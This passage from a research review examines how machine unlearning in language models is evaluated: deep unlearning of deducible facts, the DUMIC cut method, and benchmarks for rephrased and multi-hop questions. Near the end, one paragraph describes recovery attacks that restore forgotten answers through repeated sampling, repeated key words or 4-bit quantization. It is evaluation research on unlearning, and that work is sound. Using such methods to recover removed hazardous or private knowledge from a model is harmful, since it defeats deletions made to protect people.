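*BLUR* starts from questions that do not clearly belong to either the forget set or the retain set. Hu and colleagues ask whether a model that has unlearned biological weapons should still answer whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines, since Botox is a medicine but also botulinum toxin. The counterfactual definition answers this in principle. The model should respond as a retrained one would, and the retrained model would presumably have learned about the treatment from ordinary medical texts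 in the retain set.

The benchmark's joined questions are easier to construct, since the two halves share a prompt but no knowledge. Answers to retained questions usually got worse, and not only after a model had unlearned Harry Potter. When a model had unlearned a group of famous people with NPO, for example, the overlap between its answers to retained questions and the original model's answers fell from 0.19 to 0.05 once a question about one of those people came first. For hazardous science and gradient ascent, the overlap fell from 0.23 to 0.06, but that model was already badly damaged. Even when retained questions were asked on their own, its answers had a perplexity (how improbable a text is, here according to the original model) of 108, compared with 1.4 for the original model's answers. *BLUR* therefore finds that methods wrongly react to the topic of a prompt as a whole. Separating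 the medical facts about Botox from the dangerous ones is a harder test, and Hu and colleagues leave such mixed questions to future work.

They also doubt that unlearning should always aim to imitate a retrained model. A retrained model may make up an answer when asked about something it never learned. Replying "I don't know" would be more honest, but it would no longer match the retrained model, and the refusal might reveal what someone had asked to delete.

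## Facts from which the forgotten fact can be deduced

By the standard of a retrained model, an unlearned model may keep the facts about Ben, although anyone who has them can work out that Ada works for Brill. Wu and colleagues proposed a stricter goal in 2024, which they call deep unlearning. A model has deeply unlearned a fact only if the fact can't be deduced from what the model still holds. The developer therefore has to remove supporting facts as well as the target, including facts from documents that nobody has complained about. (Other researchers use similar words differently. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses "deep forgetting" for the suppression of all reasonable paraphrases, which are restatements.)

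### Rules, closure and minimal sets

Wu and colleagues write each fact as a triple of two objects and a relation. For example, (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross) means that Wyatt is Camila's child. A rule states that certain facts together imply another:

$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \land (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y).$$

Suppose a model no longer outputs that Wyatt is Camila's child, but still outputs that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. Someone who extracts those two facts can deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child.

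Let $K$ be the set of facts that the model holds before unlearning, and $L$ the list of rules. To find the deductive closure $\Omega(K, L)$, apply the rules to $K$, add every new fact, and repeat until nothing new appears. If unlearning removes the facts $U$, the model has deeply unlearned the target $k$ when

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\ L).$$

If the model has lost $k$ but the remaining facts still imply it, the unlearning was superficial.

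Removing everything in $K$ would meet this definition, so Wu and colleagues add a condition that rules out unnecessary removals. A minimal deep unlearning set is a set of facts whose removal makes the target impossible to deduce, while removing only part of the set would not. It isn't necessarily the smallest such set, since another minimal set may contain fewer facts.

Ada's case shows why there can be several. Besides $r_3$ (Ben works for Brill) and $r_4$ (Ada and Ben have the same employer), suppose the model holds two facts about a colleague called Cleo:

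- $r_5$: Cleo works for Brill.
- $r_6$: Ada and Cleo have the same employer.

The only rule is that if Ada has the same employer as someone, she works for any company that employs that person. There are now two ways to deduce $d$, one through Ben and one through Cleo. A minimal set contains $d$ and one fact from each deduction, so there are four: $\{d, r_3, r_5\}$, $\{d, r_3, r_6\}$, $\{d, r_4, r_5\}$ and $\{d, r_4, r_6\}$. As in belief contraction, there is no logical reason to prefer one of them.

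In real families, there are many more ways to deduce a fact. Finding the minimal set that best matches what a method removed can be computationally intractable, so Wu and colleagues sample minimal sets instead. Their algorithm puts the target on a removal list and looks for every way to derive it from other facts using a rule. If none of the premises in a derivation is on the list, the algorithm adds one at random. That premise may also follow from other facts, so the algorithm repeats these steps for it, and continues until every derivation of every listed fact has at least one premise on the list.

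Removing the facts on the resulting list prevents the target from being deduced, but the list may be longer than necessary. A second step goes through the list in random order and restores each fact that doesn't make the target deducible again. The facts still on the list form a minimal set. Repeating both steps with different random choices produces different sets. For more than half the facts in their dataset, Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 such sets.

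### Recall and accuracy

Since any minimal set will do, Wu and colleagues compare the removed facts $U$ with whichever set $M$ they cover best. Recall is the share of that set that the method removed:

$$\text{Recall} = \max_{M} \frac{|U \cap M|}{|M|}.$$

Accuracy is the share of all the other facts that the model keeps. If $M^*$ is the best-covered set,

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{|(K \setminus M^*) \setminus U|}{|K \setminus M^*|}.$$

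Suppose the model holds ten facts: $d$, the four facts about Ben and Cleo, and five unrelated ones. An unlearning method removes $d$, $r_3$ and one unrelated fact. The method removed two of the three facts in the best-covered minimal set, so recall is 2/3. The model keeps six of the seven facts outside that set, so accuracy is 6/7. However, $r_5$ and $r_6$ remain and together imply that Ada works for Brill, even though the scores look like partial success.

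The same is true whenever recall is below 1. If the removed facts had blocked every derivation, one could prune them down to a minimal set, as in the algorithm's second step. That set would lie entirely within the removed facts, and recall would be 1. A recall of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that the model has forgotten 80% of the target. It means that the method removed four-fifths of some sufficient set of facts, and the target can still be deduced. (In practice the measured figure can fall below the true one, because the sampling may have missed the relevant minimal set.)

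Recall also has to be read alongside accuracy, because indiscriminate loss of facts raises recall. A method that erases every fact has a recall of 1 and an accuracy of 0. Even a method that erases facts at random scores fairly well on recall, because recall is calculated against the best match among many minimal sets.

### An invented family

Wu and colleagues tested these measures on EDU-RELAT, a dataset about 100 fictitious people in a family network of up to four generations. It contains 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs) and 48 rules for deducing relationships. They invented the family because they found public databases too incomplete. One database could list country A as a neighbour of country B but not B as a neighbour of A.

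They fine-tuned four language models on the dataset, all small and old by current standards: GPT2-XL, Phi-1.5, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Then they unlearned 55 family relationships, one at a time, with gradient ascent, NPO and two methods that first train a copy of the model until it overfits the target. One, task vector, subtracts the resulting change in parameters from the original model. The other, Who's Harry Potter, lowers the probability of tokens that became more likely in the copy.

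No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any model. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 came closest. When recall was at least 0.8, its average accuracy was 0.77, so the model lost roughly 160 of its 700 facts to unlearn one. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little loss. Also removing facts from which the target could be deduced mostly damaged other family relationships, where accuracy was about 0.6 for the two Llama models, compared with over 0.8 for biographical facts.

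These results show that unlearning a fact doesn't neatly remove its supporting facts. They are weaker evidence that deep unlearning is infeasible, because the methods were given only the target fact, without the rules or a retain set. The methods had no information about which other facts to remove, so recall mostly reflects how far the damage happened to spread. Wu and colleagues also found that three of the methods did better on the two larger models. They suggest that larger models better capture how facts are connected, but four models with different designs and training data are too few to establish that.

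### Facts that a real model already holds

An invented family has simple rules, and the researchers know exactly which facts they taught the model. Wei and colleagues tried to measure the same kind of support in models that had learned facts through ordinary training. For each model, they chose 200 target facts from YAGO3-10, a database of over a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia.

For each target, their program looks up people, places and organisations that are close to it in the database. It then asks the model whether particular relations hold between them, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the possible answers. The model's uncertainty is the entropy of its answer,

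$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ are the probabilities of the three answers. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it divides its probability equally between two answers. The program keeps a fact if "yes" is the most likely answer and the entropy is at most 1. From these facts it builds a supporting subgraph, which consists of chains of up to three facts that connect the two ends of the target.

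Before using these probabilities, Wei and colleagues checked them against facts whose truth they knew. Llama-3-8B's confidence was much lower than its accuracy, with an average gap of 0.475. A simple rescaling reduced the gap to 0.031.

Another language model, o4-mini, acts as the judge. It receives the facts and their entropies, has to reason from these alone, and rates how well they support the target on a scale from 0 to 5. If $G$ is the subgraph before unlearning, $G'$ the one afterwards, and $f$ the judge's rating, the unlearning effectiveness score is

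$$\mathrm{UES} = \mathbb{E}_{e}\left[\frac{f(G, e) - f(G', e)}{f(G, e)}\right],$$

averaged over the targets $e$. If a rating drops from 5 to 4, the score for that target is 0.2. Wei and colleagues also report a figure called "Recall", but it runs the opposite way from Wu and colleagues' measure. It is the share of the original supporting facts that survive, so lower is better.

They unlearned the target facts with five methods and calculated the effectiveness score twice, once from the target fact alone and once from the whole subgraph. In most settings the second score was at least 20% lower. With one version of NPO on the Llama model, for example, it was 0.010 instead of 0.181. These percentages can mislead, because several of the largest belong to methods that had hardly unlearned anything. A drop of 365% is the difference between −0.020 and −0.093. In absolute terms, the two scores differed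 by less than 0.2 in all but one setting, but testing only the target always gave the higher score.

Only two runs scored above 0.9 on the whole subgraph, and in both the model changed at least 39% of its answers about nearby facts that had no bearing on the target. The best compromise was probably another run of NPO on Llama, which scored 0.585 and left 94% of those answers unchanged. It also removed 94% of the supporting facts, but the judge could often still deduce the target from those that remained.

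The judge's reasoning is questionable in some cases. After unlearning, a model was no longer confident that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It retained the facts that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the target from these two facts, but an owner may buy a building that someone else designed. In another example, the model lost the fact that Alexander Morten played for Wanderers F.C. but retained the fact that he worked there, which is closer to a restatement of the target than to a supporting fact. The subgraph can even contain the target itself if the model retains it.

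Three doctoral students rated the evidence for 50 targets, and their average ratings correlated strongly with the judge's. The exceptions show how hard the task is for both. In one case, the students gave a 0 because they missed the target fact in a list of 47. In another, they gave a 4 for the claim that Mooresville is in Iredell County, based on a chain of statements that put a whole county inside a town. The judge found a different, invalid chain and gave a 1.

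### Cutting every path

Wei and colleagues measured the problem. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues, including much of the same group, proposed a remedy called DUMIC (deep unlearning via minimum inferential cuts). It selects which supporting facts to remove, then passes them to an ordinary unlearning method such as NPO.

If the target fact is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, DUMIC starts by asking the original model for facts about Ron and collects the people and things in its response. Because a model may represent a relevant person without mentioning them, DUMIC also finds candidates with the Jacobian lens, a tool that decodes words from the activations in a model's intermediate layers. It then asks the model how each candidate is related to Ron, and continues the search from every confirmed relation until it reaches Ginny or a maximum path length.

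A path can connect two people without being evidence of how they are related. For example, Ron and Ginny both go to Hogwarts, but so do hundreds of people who are not their siblings. A second language model therefore examines each path and discards it if its facts do not support the target. A multiple-choice test then checks that the original model knows the facts on the remaining paths.

These paths form a graph in which people and things are the points and facts are the links. A cut is a set of facts whose removal breaks every path from Ron to Ginny. Each fact $t$ has a cost, which is the original model's confidence in it, $u(t)$, and DUMIC chooses the cut $S$ with the lowest total cost:

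$$S^* = \arg\min_{S} \sum_{t \in S} u(t).$$

For example, suppose the fact that Ron and Ginny are siblings can be deduced by one path through their father, Arthur, and another through their mother, Molly. In this invented example, the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.7 that he is Ginny's, 0.8 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.6 that she is Ginny's. The cut with the lowest total confidence, 1.3, removes the two facts about Ginny's parents and leaves the two about Ron's. The forget set then consists of the two removed facts and the sibling relation itself.

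To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues treat a path as only as strong as its weakest fact, because a reasoner needs all of them. The confidence of a path $P$ is

$$C(P) = \min_{t \in P} u(t).$$

A path scores 1 if the unlearned model gets any of its facts wrong or has zero confidence in one. Otherwise its score is the proportional loss of confidence,

$$s(P) = 1 - \frac{C_{\text{after}}(P)}{C_{\text{before}}(P)}.$$

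If the weakest fact on a path has a confidence of 0.8 before unlearning and 0.6 afterwards, and the model still answers all the questions correctly, the path scores 0.25. The effectiveness score averages the path scores for each target, then averages the results across targets. It has the same name as Wei and colleagues' score but doesn't use a judge's rating of the evidence as a whole, so the two scores are not comparable.

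### Results on two larger models

Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. They extracted 4,122 facts from the seven Harry Potter novels and, for each model, chose as targets the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths. These targets make the problem harder than typical facts would. They compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets plus every supporting fact the search found, and the targets plus only the facts in the cut.

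The table gives results for NPO with and without a loss term for the retain set. "Nearby" is the share of answers about neighbouring facts that stayed the same. "Reasoning" is the score on a standard set of reasoning tasks, on which the original Gemma model scored 0.814.

| Method and forget set | Qwen: effectiveness | Qwen: nearby | Gemma: effectiveness | Gemma: nearby | Gemma: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
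| NPO, targets only | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.568 | 0.897 | 0.746 |
| NPO, all supporting facts | 0.965 | 0.647 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| NPO, cut | 0.926 | 0.777 | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.712 |
| NPO with retain term, targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| NPO with retain term, all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |
| NPO with retain term, cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |

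Removing every supporting fact produced the highest effectiveness scores and did the most damage. Gemma's perfect score is a reason to doubt the measure. After the removal, Gemma answered every question about nearby facts differently from the original model, which is worse than it would do by guessing. Yet its score on a general knowledge test, which compares the probabilities of the possible answers, fell only from 0.760 to 0.732. It had probably kept much of its knowledge but lost the ability to answer questions in the required form. The effectiveness score counts any wrong answer as a broken path, so it doesn't separate lost knowledge from a failure to answer in that form.

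The cut avoided this collapse and still did better than unlearning the targets alone. On Qwen, however, plain NPO changed 22% of the answers about nearby facts with the cut, and 11% with the targets alone. Rinberg and colleagues found the same concentration of damage around the target, as did *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026).

Some of the improvement comes from the size of the forget set. For Qwen, the cut added 136 facts to the 100 targets. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the targets-only set to 236 examples, its effectiveness score with plain NPO rose from 0.794 to 0.893, three-quarters of the way to the cut's 0.926. The larger targets-only set also kept more nearby knowledge than the cut did (0.870 against 0.777). With this method, choosing the supporting facts carefully raised the effectiveness score by 0.033 and lowered the nearby-knowledge score by 0.093. The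 tradeoff was much better for NPO with the retain term, where the cut gained 0.167 in effectiveness and lost 0.033 in nearby knowledge. Across all five methods, the extra examples account for between a third and three-quarters of the gain.

The results also depend on how the model is trained. Those above come from adjusting all of its parameters. Wang and colleagues also tried LoRA, which uses less compute by training only a small set of added parameters. Unlearning only the targets with LoRA and plain NPO gave Qwen a score of −0.168, which means the supporting paths became stronger on balance. The cut raised the score to 0.337, still far below the 0.926 achieved with full training.

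As with recall, a high average can hide a failure. The evaluation used about 32 supporting paths for each target on Qwen. If all of the shortfall from a perfect score came from untouched paths, a score of 0.926 would leave two or three of them per target, and one is enough to deduce the forgotten fact. Some of the shortfall will come from paths that were weakened but not broken, so the true number of untouched paths may be lower. The share of targets with no surviving path would be a more useful measure.

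### Paths that the search misses

DUMIC can cut only the paths it finds. On Qwen, the search found 2,618 valid paths, with at least one for 96% of the targets. On Gemma, it found 1,376, with at least one for 93%. Searching the graph built from the novels gave 3,197 paths for Qwen and 2,794 for Gemma. Without the Jacobian lens, the search found paths for only 91% of the targets on Qwen and 76% on Gemma. The larger gap in coverage on Gemma may partly explain why the cut was less effective there.

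Finding one path for a target also achieves much less than finding them all. Wang and colleagues' definition reflects this by making deep unlearning of a fact relative to a given set of paths. If that set is empty, the definition reduces to superficial unlearning. Wei and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own test, since their subgraphs may leave out relevant facts and a real adversary may reason better than the judge.

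The method became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score for five unlearning methods was 0.991 with 50 targets, 0.915 with 100 and 0.729 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search covered the additional targets less well. Poorer coverage can't be the whole explanation, because all five methods used the same search and their results still differed widely. With 200 targets, gradient ascent still scored 0.841, while SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, fell to 0.485. Some methods apparently work less well on a larger forget set even when the paths are known. A request to forget a whole novel would also involve far more than 200 facts.

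### Leaving the supporting facts in place

Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, take almost the opposite approach. They also use NPO to suppress the target, but for each target they train the model to preserve ten related facts, which they call anchors. They then test whether the model can still reach the forgotten fact by reasoning, with questions that require two or three steps. (Other benchmarks also use questions that need an inference, such as *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), which covers six forms of logical argument.)

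On Llama-3-8B, the method raised the unlearning score on these multi-step questions from 0.112 to 1.000, the maximum. The score is 1 minus the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. Overlap on unrelated facts about the same subjects fell only from 0.728 to 0.698, so the method appears to achieve deep unlearning with little loss of unrelated facts.

The two approaches make different assumptions about who combines the facts. Dahal and colleagues show that the model no longer combines them to answer a single question. A person who asks about each fact separately may still be able to deduce the forgotten one, and the training deliberately preserves facts close to the target. Deep unlearning, as Wu and colleagues define it, also guards against such deduction by a user. The appropriate assumption depends on whether the developer is worried about what the model will output or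 what a determined user can learn from it.

### Removing facts that nobody objected to

The main objection to deep unlearning is that it may remove supporting facts that should be kept. Hiding Ada's employer may require the model to forget who employs Ben, even though Ben's record was never in the forget set and he may want it to stay. If the model learned Ben's employer from a retained document, a model retrained without $d$ would learn it too.

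Perfect data-level unlearning scores poorly on Wu and colleagues' measure. A model retrained on every fact in EDU-RELAT except the target would lose one fact and keep all the supporting ones, so if the smallest minimal set had ten members, the model's recall would be 0.1. Yoon and colleagues would consider this model correctly unlearned, because a properly unlearned model may still answer from retained data.

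Deep unlearning can still be useful despite this objection, but a surviving path is evidence only that someone can recover the target, not that the forget set still influences the model. Some supporting facts may come from the forget set, but neither Wei and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues check this. Comparison with a model retrained without the forget set would show which ones do. Supporting facts that the retrained model lacks should be removed whatever the purpose of the request, but those it has should be removed only if the aim is to make the target impossible to recover.

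The published measures also understate the harm done by removing supporting facts. Wu and colleagues calculate accuracy over the facts outside the minimal set, and the tests of nearby knowledge in the two later studies leave out every fact in the supporting subgraph. A method that removed exactly the right supporting facts would therefore appear to have done no harm, even though nobody asked the model to forget any of the 136 facts in DUMIC's cut for Qwen. Counting these facts as losses would be fairer, particularly when they concern other people.

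DUMIC tries to limit this harm by choosing the cut that removes the facts the model is least sure of, but a model's confidence in a fact is a poor guide to the fact's importance. Models tend to be less sure of facts about obscure people than about famous ones, so the method would presumably remove facts about obscure people first.

Removing supporting facts may also achieve little if they are public. Anyone can look up Ben's employer on the company's website and combine it with what the model still reveals about Ada. The developer would have damaged the model's knowledge of Ben without protecting Ada. It might then be better to remove $r_4$, which links Ada to Ben, if that fact isn't also public.

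Another objection is that the verdict depends on the rules. More rules, whether true or false, mean more ways to derive the target and so more facts to remove. Besides the rule that ignores stepchildren, Wu and colleagues list one which says that if a man's wife is someone's child, the man is that person's child too. Taken literally, this rule counts every son-in-law as a son. A developer who followed it might delete true facts to block an invalid deduction. Wei and colleagues avoid such rules by using a judge, but the Mooresville case shows how far two judges can disagree.

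Developers could address part of the problem by changing the weights in DUMIC's cut. They could give a high weight to facts that matter to other people or that the model needs for other tasks, and an infinite weight to facts that must stay. The cut would then avoid these protected facts wherever removing others would also block the deduction. If even one path consisted entirely of facts that must stay, no acceptable cut would exist. The developer would have to give up one of those facts, suppress the conclusion in the model's outputs, or accept that people can still deduce it.

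## Question sets for restatements and consequences

Finding every path to a forgotten fact takes a list of rules or a long search, so most evaluators instead write questions whose answers depend on the fact and count how many the unlearned model gets right. *Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) tests, for example, whether a model that has unlearned who runs Tesla can still name the birthplace of Tesla's chief executive. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one that developed DUMIC) introduces UGBench, a benchmark with four types of question. *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2025) generates new questions for each model, and *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* turns known facts into six forms of logical argument.

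| Benchmark | Source of the facts | Test items | Models | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | MQuAKE, a set of linked facts from Wikidata | Up to 1,046 facts to forget and 1,036 questions that depend on them | Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-Mini | 3, with and without training on retained facts |
| Wang and colleagues | TOFU, Harry Potter, and ZsRE, a dataset from research on editing | 40 to 400 rephrased questions for TOFU and 50 for Harry Potter; 96 reversed, 73 with another name and 259 one-hop for ZsRE | Phi-1.3B, Llama 2 7B | 13 |
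| Shah and colleagues | The tested model's own statements about celebrities and TOFU's authors | 100 sampled for each type | Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini, Granite-3.2-8B | 12 |
| *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* | MQuAKE and the Harry Potter books | 500 per form from MQuAKE; 100 per form from the books according to the text, 50 according to a table | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B | 6 |

### One fact, ten questions

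Suppose a model must forget that Ada works for Brill ($d$) but may keep $r_1$ (Brill's staff work in Ghent), $r_3$ (Ben works for Brill) and $r_4$ (Ada and Ben have the same employer). It may also keep three new facts: Ada's full name is Adriana Peeters, she won last year's city chess tournament, and her employer is Brill, Corvin or Delvaux.

| Type | Question | Answer | Relation to $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
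| Rephrased | Which company is Ada's employer? | Brill | Restatement |
| Another name | Who employs Adriana Peeters? | Brill | Restatement |
| Reversed | Besides Ben, who works for Brill? | Ada | Restatement |
| Description | Who employs last year's chess champion? | Brill | Restatement, through a retained fact |
| Shared property | Which employer do Ada and Ben share? | Brill | Restatement, joined to $r_3$ |
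| Chain | In which city do the staff of Ada's employer work? | Ghent | Consequence |
| Modus ponens (applying a rule to a case) | Where does Ada work? | Ghent | Consequence |
| Modus tollens (reasoning back from a false conclusion) | Eva works only in Antwerp. Can she have the same employer as Ada? | No | Consequence |
| Elimination | If Ada works for neither Corvin nor Delvaux, who employs her? | Brill | Leads back to $d$ |
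| Supporting fact | Who has the same employer as Ada? | Ben | Leads back to $d$, with $r_3$ |

UGBench covers rephrasing, other names, reversal and chains. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* covers chains, both rules of inference, other names, shared properties and elimination. Shah and colleagues mostly replace a name with a description. For example, they ask who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance instead of who wrote *The Shining*. None of the four question sets has a separate type for supporting facts, which Wei and colleagues designed their subgraphs to capture.

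The term "one-hop" means different things in different papers. In UGBench, it describes a question that needs one fact besides the forgotten one. Shah and colleagues use it for a direct question, and would call UGBench's version "two-hop".

### How well restatements disappear

UGBench scores answers to its Harry Potter and ZsRE questions with F1, which is 100 when an answer has exactly the same words as the correct one. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter facts, Llama 2 scored 91.7 on the original questions and 90.8 on rephrased ones, compared with 39.9 and 36.4 for a retrained model. The model had hardly forgotten even the original questions, though Wang and colleagues present such results as a failure to generalise.

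Their experiment on a distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gives a better comparison, because unlearning had more effect there. With NPO and a retain term, F1 was 52.9 on the original questions, 53.1 on rephrased ones and 72.3 on one-hop questions, which ask for a consequence. The one-hop questions may simply have been easier, since the experiment reports no scores from before unlearning or from a retrained model.

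The ZsRE results for Phi-1.3B compare three types. One method included in the results only instructs the model, in its prompt, to answer as if it had never known the subject. Another, Wang and colleagues' PERMU, adds noise to the most influential words of a question and trains the model towards the predictions it makes when the noise prevents it from recalling the answer.

| Model (F1; lower means more forgotten) | Reversed | Another name | One-hop |
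|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 50.1 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 83.5 | 92.4 | 98.3 |
| NPO | 84.3 | 92.2 | 98.8 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 84.9 | 63.9 | 80.5 |
| PERMU | 72.5 | 85.5 | 83.7 |

The instruction worked best on questions with another name, although it changes no parameters and so removes nothing from the model. Two details make the table less reliable. The retrained model has identical scores on every measure for reversed questions and questions with another name, which is unlikely for two different question sets and may be a copying error. Scores above 98 on one-hop questions are surprising for such a small model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on the dataset before unlearning, and if that training included the one-hop questions, they test memorised answers rather than inference.

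### Facts trained in several wordings

How easily a model forgets a restatement also depends on how many wordings of the fact were in its training data. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on 862 facts about an invented family and on TOFU's fictitious authors. They trained on one wording of some facts and three of others, then tested the models with wordings used in neither training nor unlearning.

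Each score is the area under a curve that tracks how much knowledge of the forget set and the retain set is left as unlearning gets stronger. A score of 0.5 means that the model loses both kinds of knowledge at the same rate, and a higher score is better. For Llama 2 on the family facts, with gradient ascent, the score fell from 0.62 when every fact had one wording to 0.56 when only the facts to be forgotten had three wordings. For Gemma 2 it fell from 0.57 to 0.52, but on the TOFU facts it fell only from 0.59 to 0.58.

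Facts that a model learned in several wordings are therefore harder to unlearn, at least when the other facts have only one wording each. When every fact had three wordings, the score was 0.63 for both Llama 2 and Gemma 2, slightly better than with one wording per fact. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wording helps a model organise its knowledge so that individual facts are easier to target. However, a fact with three wordings appears three times as often, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of wording from that of repetition.

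Putting facts together in one paragraph had a larger effect. When the training text was a paragraph about each person and only some of its facts were to be unlearned, Llama 2's score on the family facts dropped to 0.50, meaning unlearning was not selective at all. Giving each fact its own sentence within the paragraph raised the score to 0.61. Benchmarks like TOFU, which present facts as separate questions and answers, may therefore make unlearning look easier than it is for ordinary prose.

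### Chains of facts

Choi and colleagues made models unlearn single facts, then tested them on questions that needed two to four facts, usually only one of which had been forgotten. They also tested questions of this kind that needed only retained facts. Without training on retained facts, every method severely damaged the model, so the table shows NPO with that training. The scores are the percentage of questions for which the model ranked the right answer first.

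| Model and questions | Forget set, before | Forget set, after | Retain set, before | Retain set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, direct | 99.2 | 66.8 | 98.9 | 94.4 |
| Llama, chains | 98.1 | 90.0 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Phi, direct | 89.1 | 36.6 | 87.7 | 73.3 |
| Phi, chains | 81.4 | 88.5 | 81.5 | 90.2 |

After subtracting the change in accuracy on retained questions, which has nothing to do with the forgotten facts, Llama's accuracy drops by about 28 points on direct questions but only 5 on chains. Phi's drops by 38 points on direct questions and less than 2 on chains. Unlearning a fact therefore had little effect on accuracy on its consequences.

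Shah and colleagues found a smaller gap with a different kind of chain. They build their questions by asking the original model about a person such as Stephen King, converting the response into facts, and then asking about the people and things those facts mention. The model also judges which facts are relevant and which names refer to the same thing. This takes 228 to 1,942 model calls per person, but the resulting graph of facts can test any number of unlearning methods. It covered about 78% of the questions in RWKU, a benchmark about 200 celebrities, and 66% of those in TOFU.

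Across 12 unlearning methods, the unlearned Llama models correctly answered an average of 20.1% of direct questions, 27.0% of two-hop questions and 33.9% of three-hop questions. The original model's accuracy fell as the number of hops increased, from 98.6% to 97.2% to 84.1%. The unlearned models therefore retained 20% of the original score on direct questions and 40% on three-hop questions. Using aliases for the intermediate entities in two-hop questions raised accuracy by another 2.4 points.

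These scores are much lower than those of Choi and colleagues, but the two studies differ in what they unlearned and what they asked, as well as in their unlearning methods. Shah and colleagues unlearned a whole person, and the answer to most of their questions is that person's name. Choi and colleagues unlearned one link in a chain and asked for the answer at the end of it, so their test is closer to a test of consequences.

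Shah and colleagues decoded the model's activations for their Stephen King example and found a possible explanation for the surviving knowledge. For a direct question, King appeared in the middle layers. For a two-hop question, the book appeared first and King only in later layers, which unlearning may have left intact. They describe this result as qualitative, and establishing it would take many more examples.

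### Six forms of argument

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* tests whether chains are representative of other inferences. Its measure, forget quality, is

$$\mathrm{FQ} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}},$$

where $A$ is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. A model that gets none of them right after unlearning scores 100%, and a model that improves has a negative score. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with four of the six methods, including attention shifting, which trains the model to pay less attention to important words in the forget set.

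| Question form | Gradient ascent | NPO | RMU | Attention shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 72.0 | 71.9 | 22.0 | 5.8 |
| Chain | 82.8 | 60.6 | 33.0 | −16.3 |
| Modus ponens | 76.7 | 63.0 | 6.8 | −54.8 |
| Modus tollens | 88.6 | 26.8 | 10.6 | −43.9 |
| Another name | 69.1 | 59.9 | 81.6 | 61.5 |
| Shared property | 74.7 | 44.3 | 87.9 | 72.5 |
| Elimination | 33.3 | 31.4 | 81.3 | 71.0 |

No question form was the hardest for every method to suppress. Gradient ascent was least effective on elimination questions, while RMU suppressed those well but failed on modus ponens. After gradient ascent, the model did relatively worse on four of the six indirect forms than on direct questions, so indirect questions were not always harder to suppress.

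The benchmark also tests whether a model can be made to answer questions correctly again after it has stopped doing so. Its abstract mentions light further training as an example of a recovery attack, but none of its three tests trains the model. The first samples five answers from the model's output distribution and counts a success if any of them is right. The second repeats key words from the question, and the third stores the parameters at 4-bit precision. After NPO on Llama, lower precision recovered 82% of the answers to both direct and indirect questions. Random sampling recovered 49% of the direct answers and 59% of the indirect ones.

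### Wrong answers from models that still know the fact

A model can fail an indirect question because it reasons badly or because it never connected the facts. In the experiments on wording, before any unlearning, Llama 2 gave a probability of 0.95 to family facts in the wording it was trained on and only 0.47 to the same facts in new wordings. A low score on restatements after unlearning would partly reflect this lower initial probability.

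The simplest control is to use only questions that the original model answered correctly, as Shah and colleagues set out to do. The original model should then score 100%, but theirs scored 84.1% on three-hop questions, which suggests that the filter was not fully applied to the published figures. The forget quality metric instead divides by the original model's score, which adjusts for the average difficulty of a question form but not for differences between individual questions.

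Neither control detects whether unlearning itself damaged the model's reasoning. To check that, a tester needs retained questions with the same structure, like the chains of retained facts in *Breaking Chains*. When Choi and colleagues enlarged the forget set, models answered fewer of the forgotten chains, but their performance on retained chains declined similarly, so the first drop may not reflect better forgetting. A general reasoning test is a cruder substitute. On such a test in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, the PALU method halved Llama's score, so some of the method's apparent forgetting may be lost reasoning ability.

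Results also depend on the scoring method. The original Llama model ranked the right answer first for 98.1% of the forgotten chains, but its written answers overlapped with the correct ones by only 29.2%. Overlap can also penalise correct answers that are worded differently. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* gives the example of a question about whom the prison Azkaban is for. The expected answer is "magical criminals", and a correct description in other words scores only 0.12. The paper therefore uses a language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

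### Right answers from models that have forgotten it

Some questions have answers that are easy to guess. In an example from *Breaking Chains*, the original model had to name the continent of a French rugby club's home country. It placed the club in the United Kingdom and still gave the right answer, Europe. Asking about each step separately would have exposed the mistake.

Guessing also lowers forget quality. Suppose an elimination question leaves four equally likely candidates, and the original model answers 80% of such questions correctly. A model that has forgotten everything but still guesses will get 25% right, so its forget quality is 69% instead of 100%. Subtracting the chance rate $g$ from both scores corrects this:

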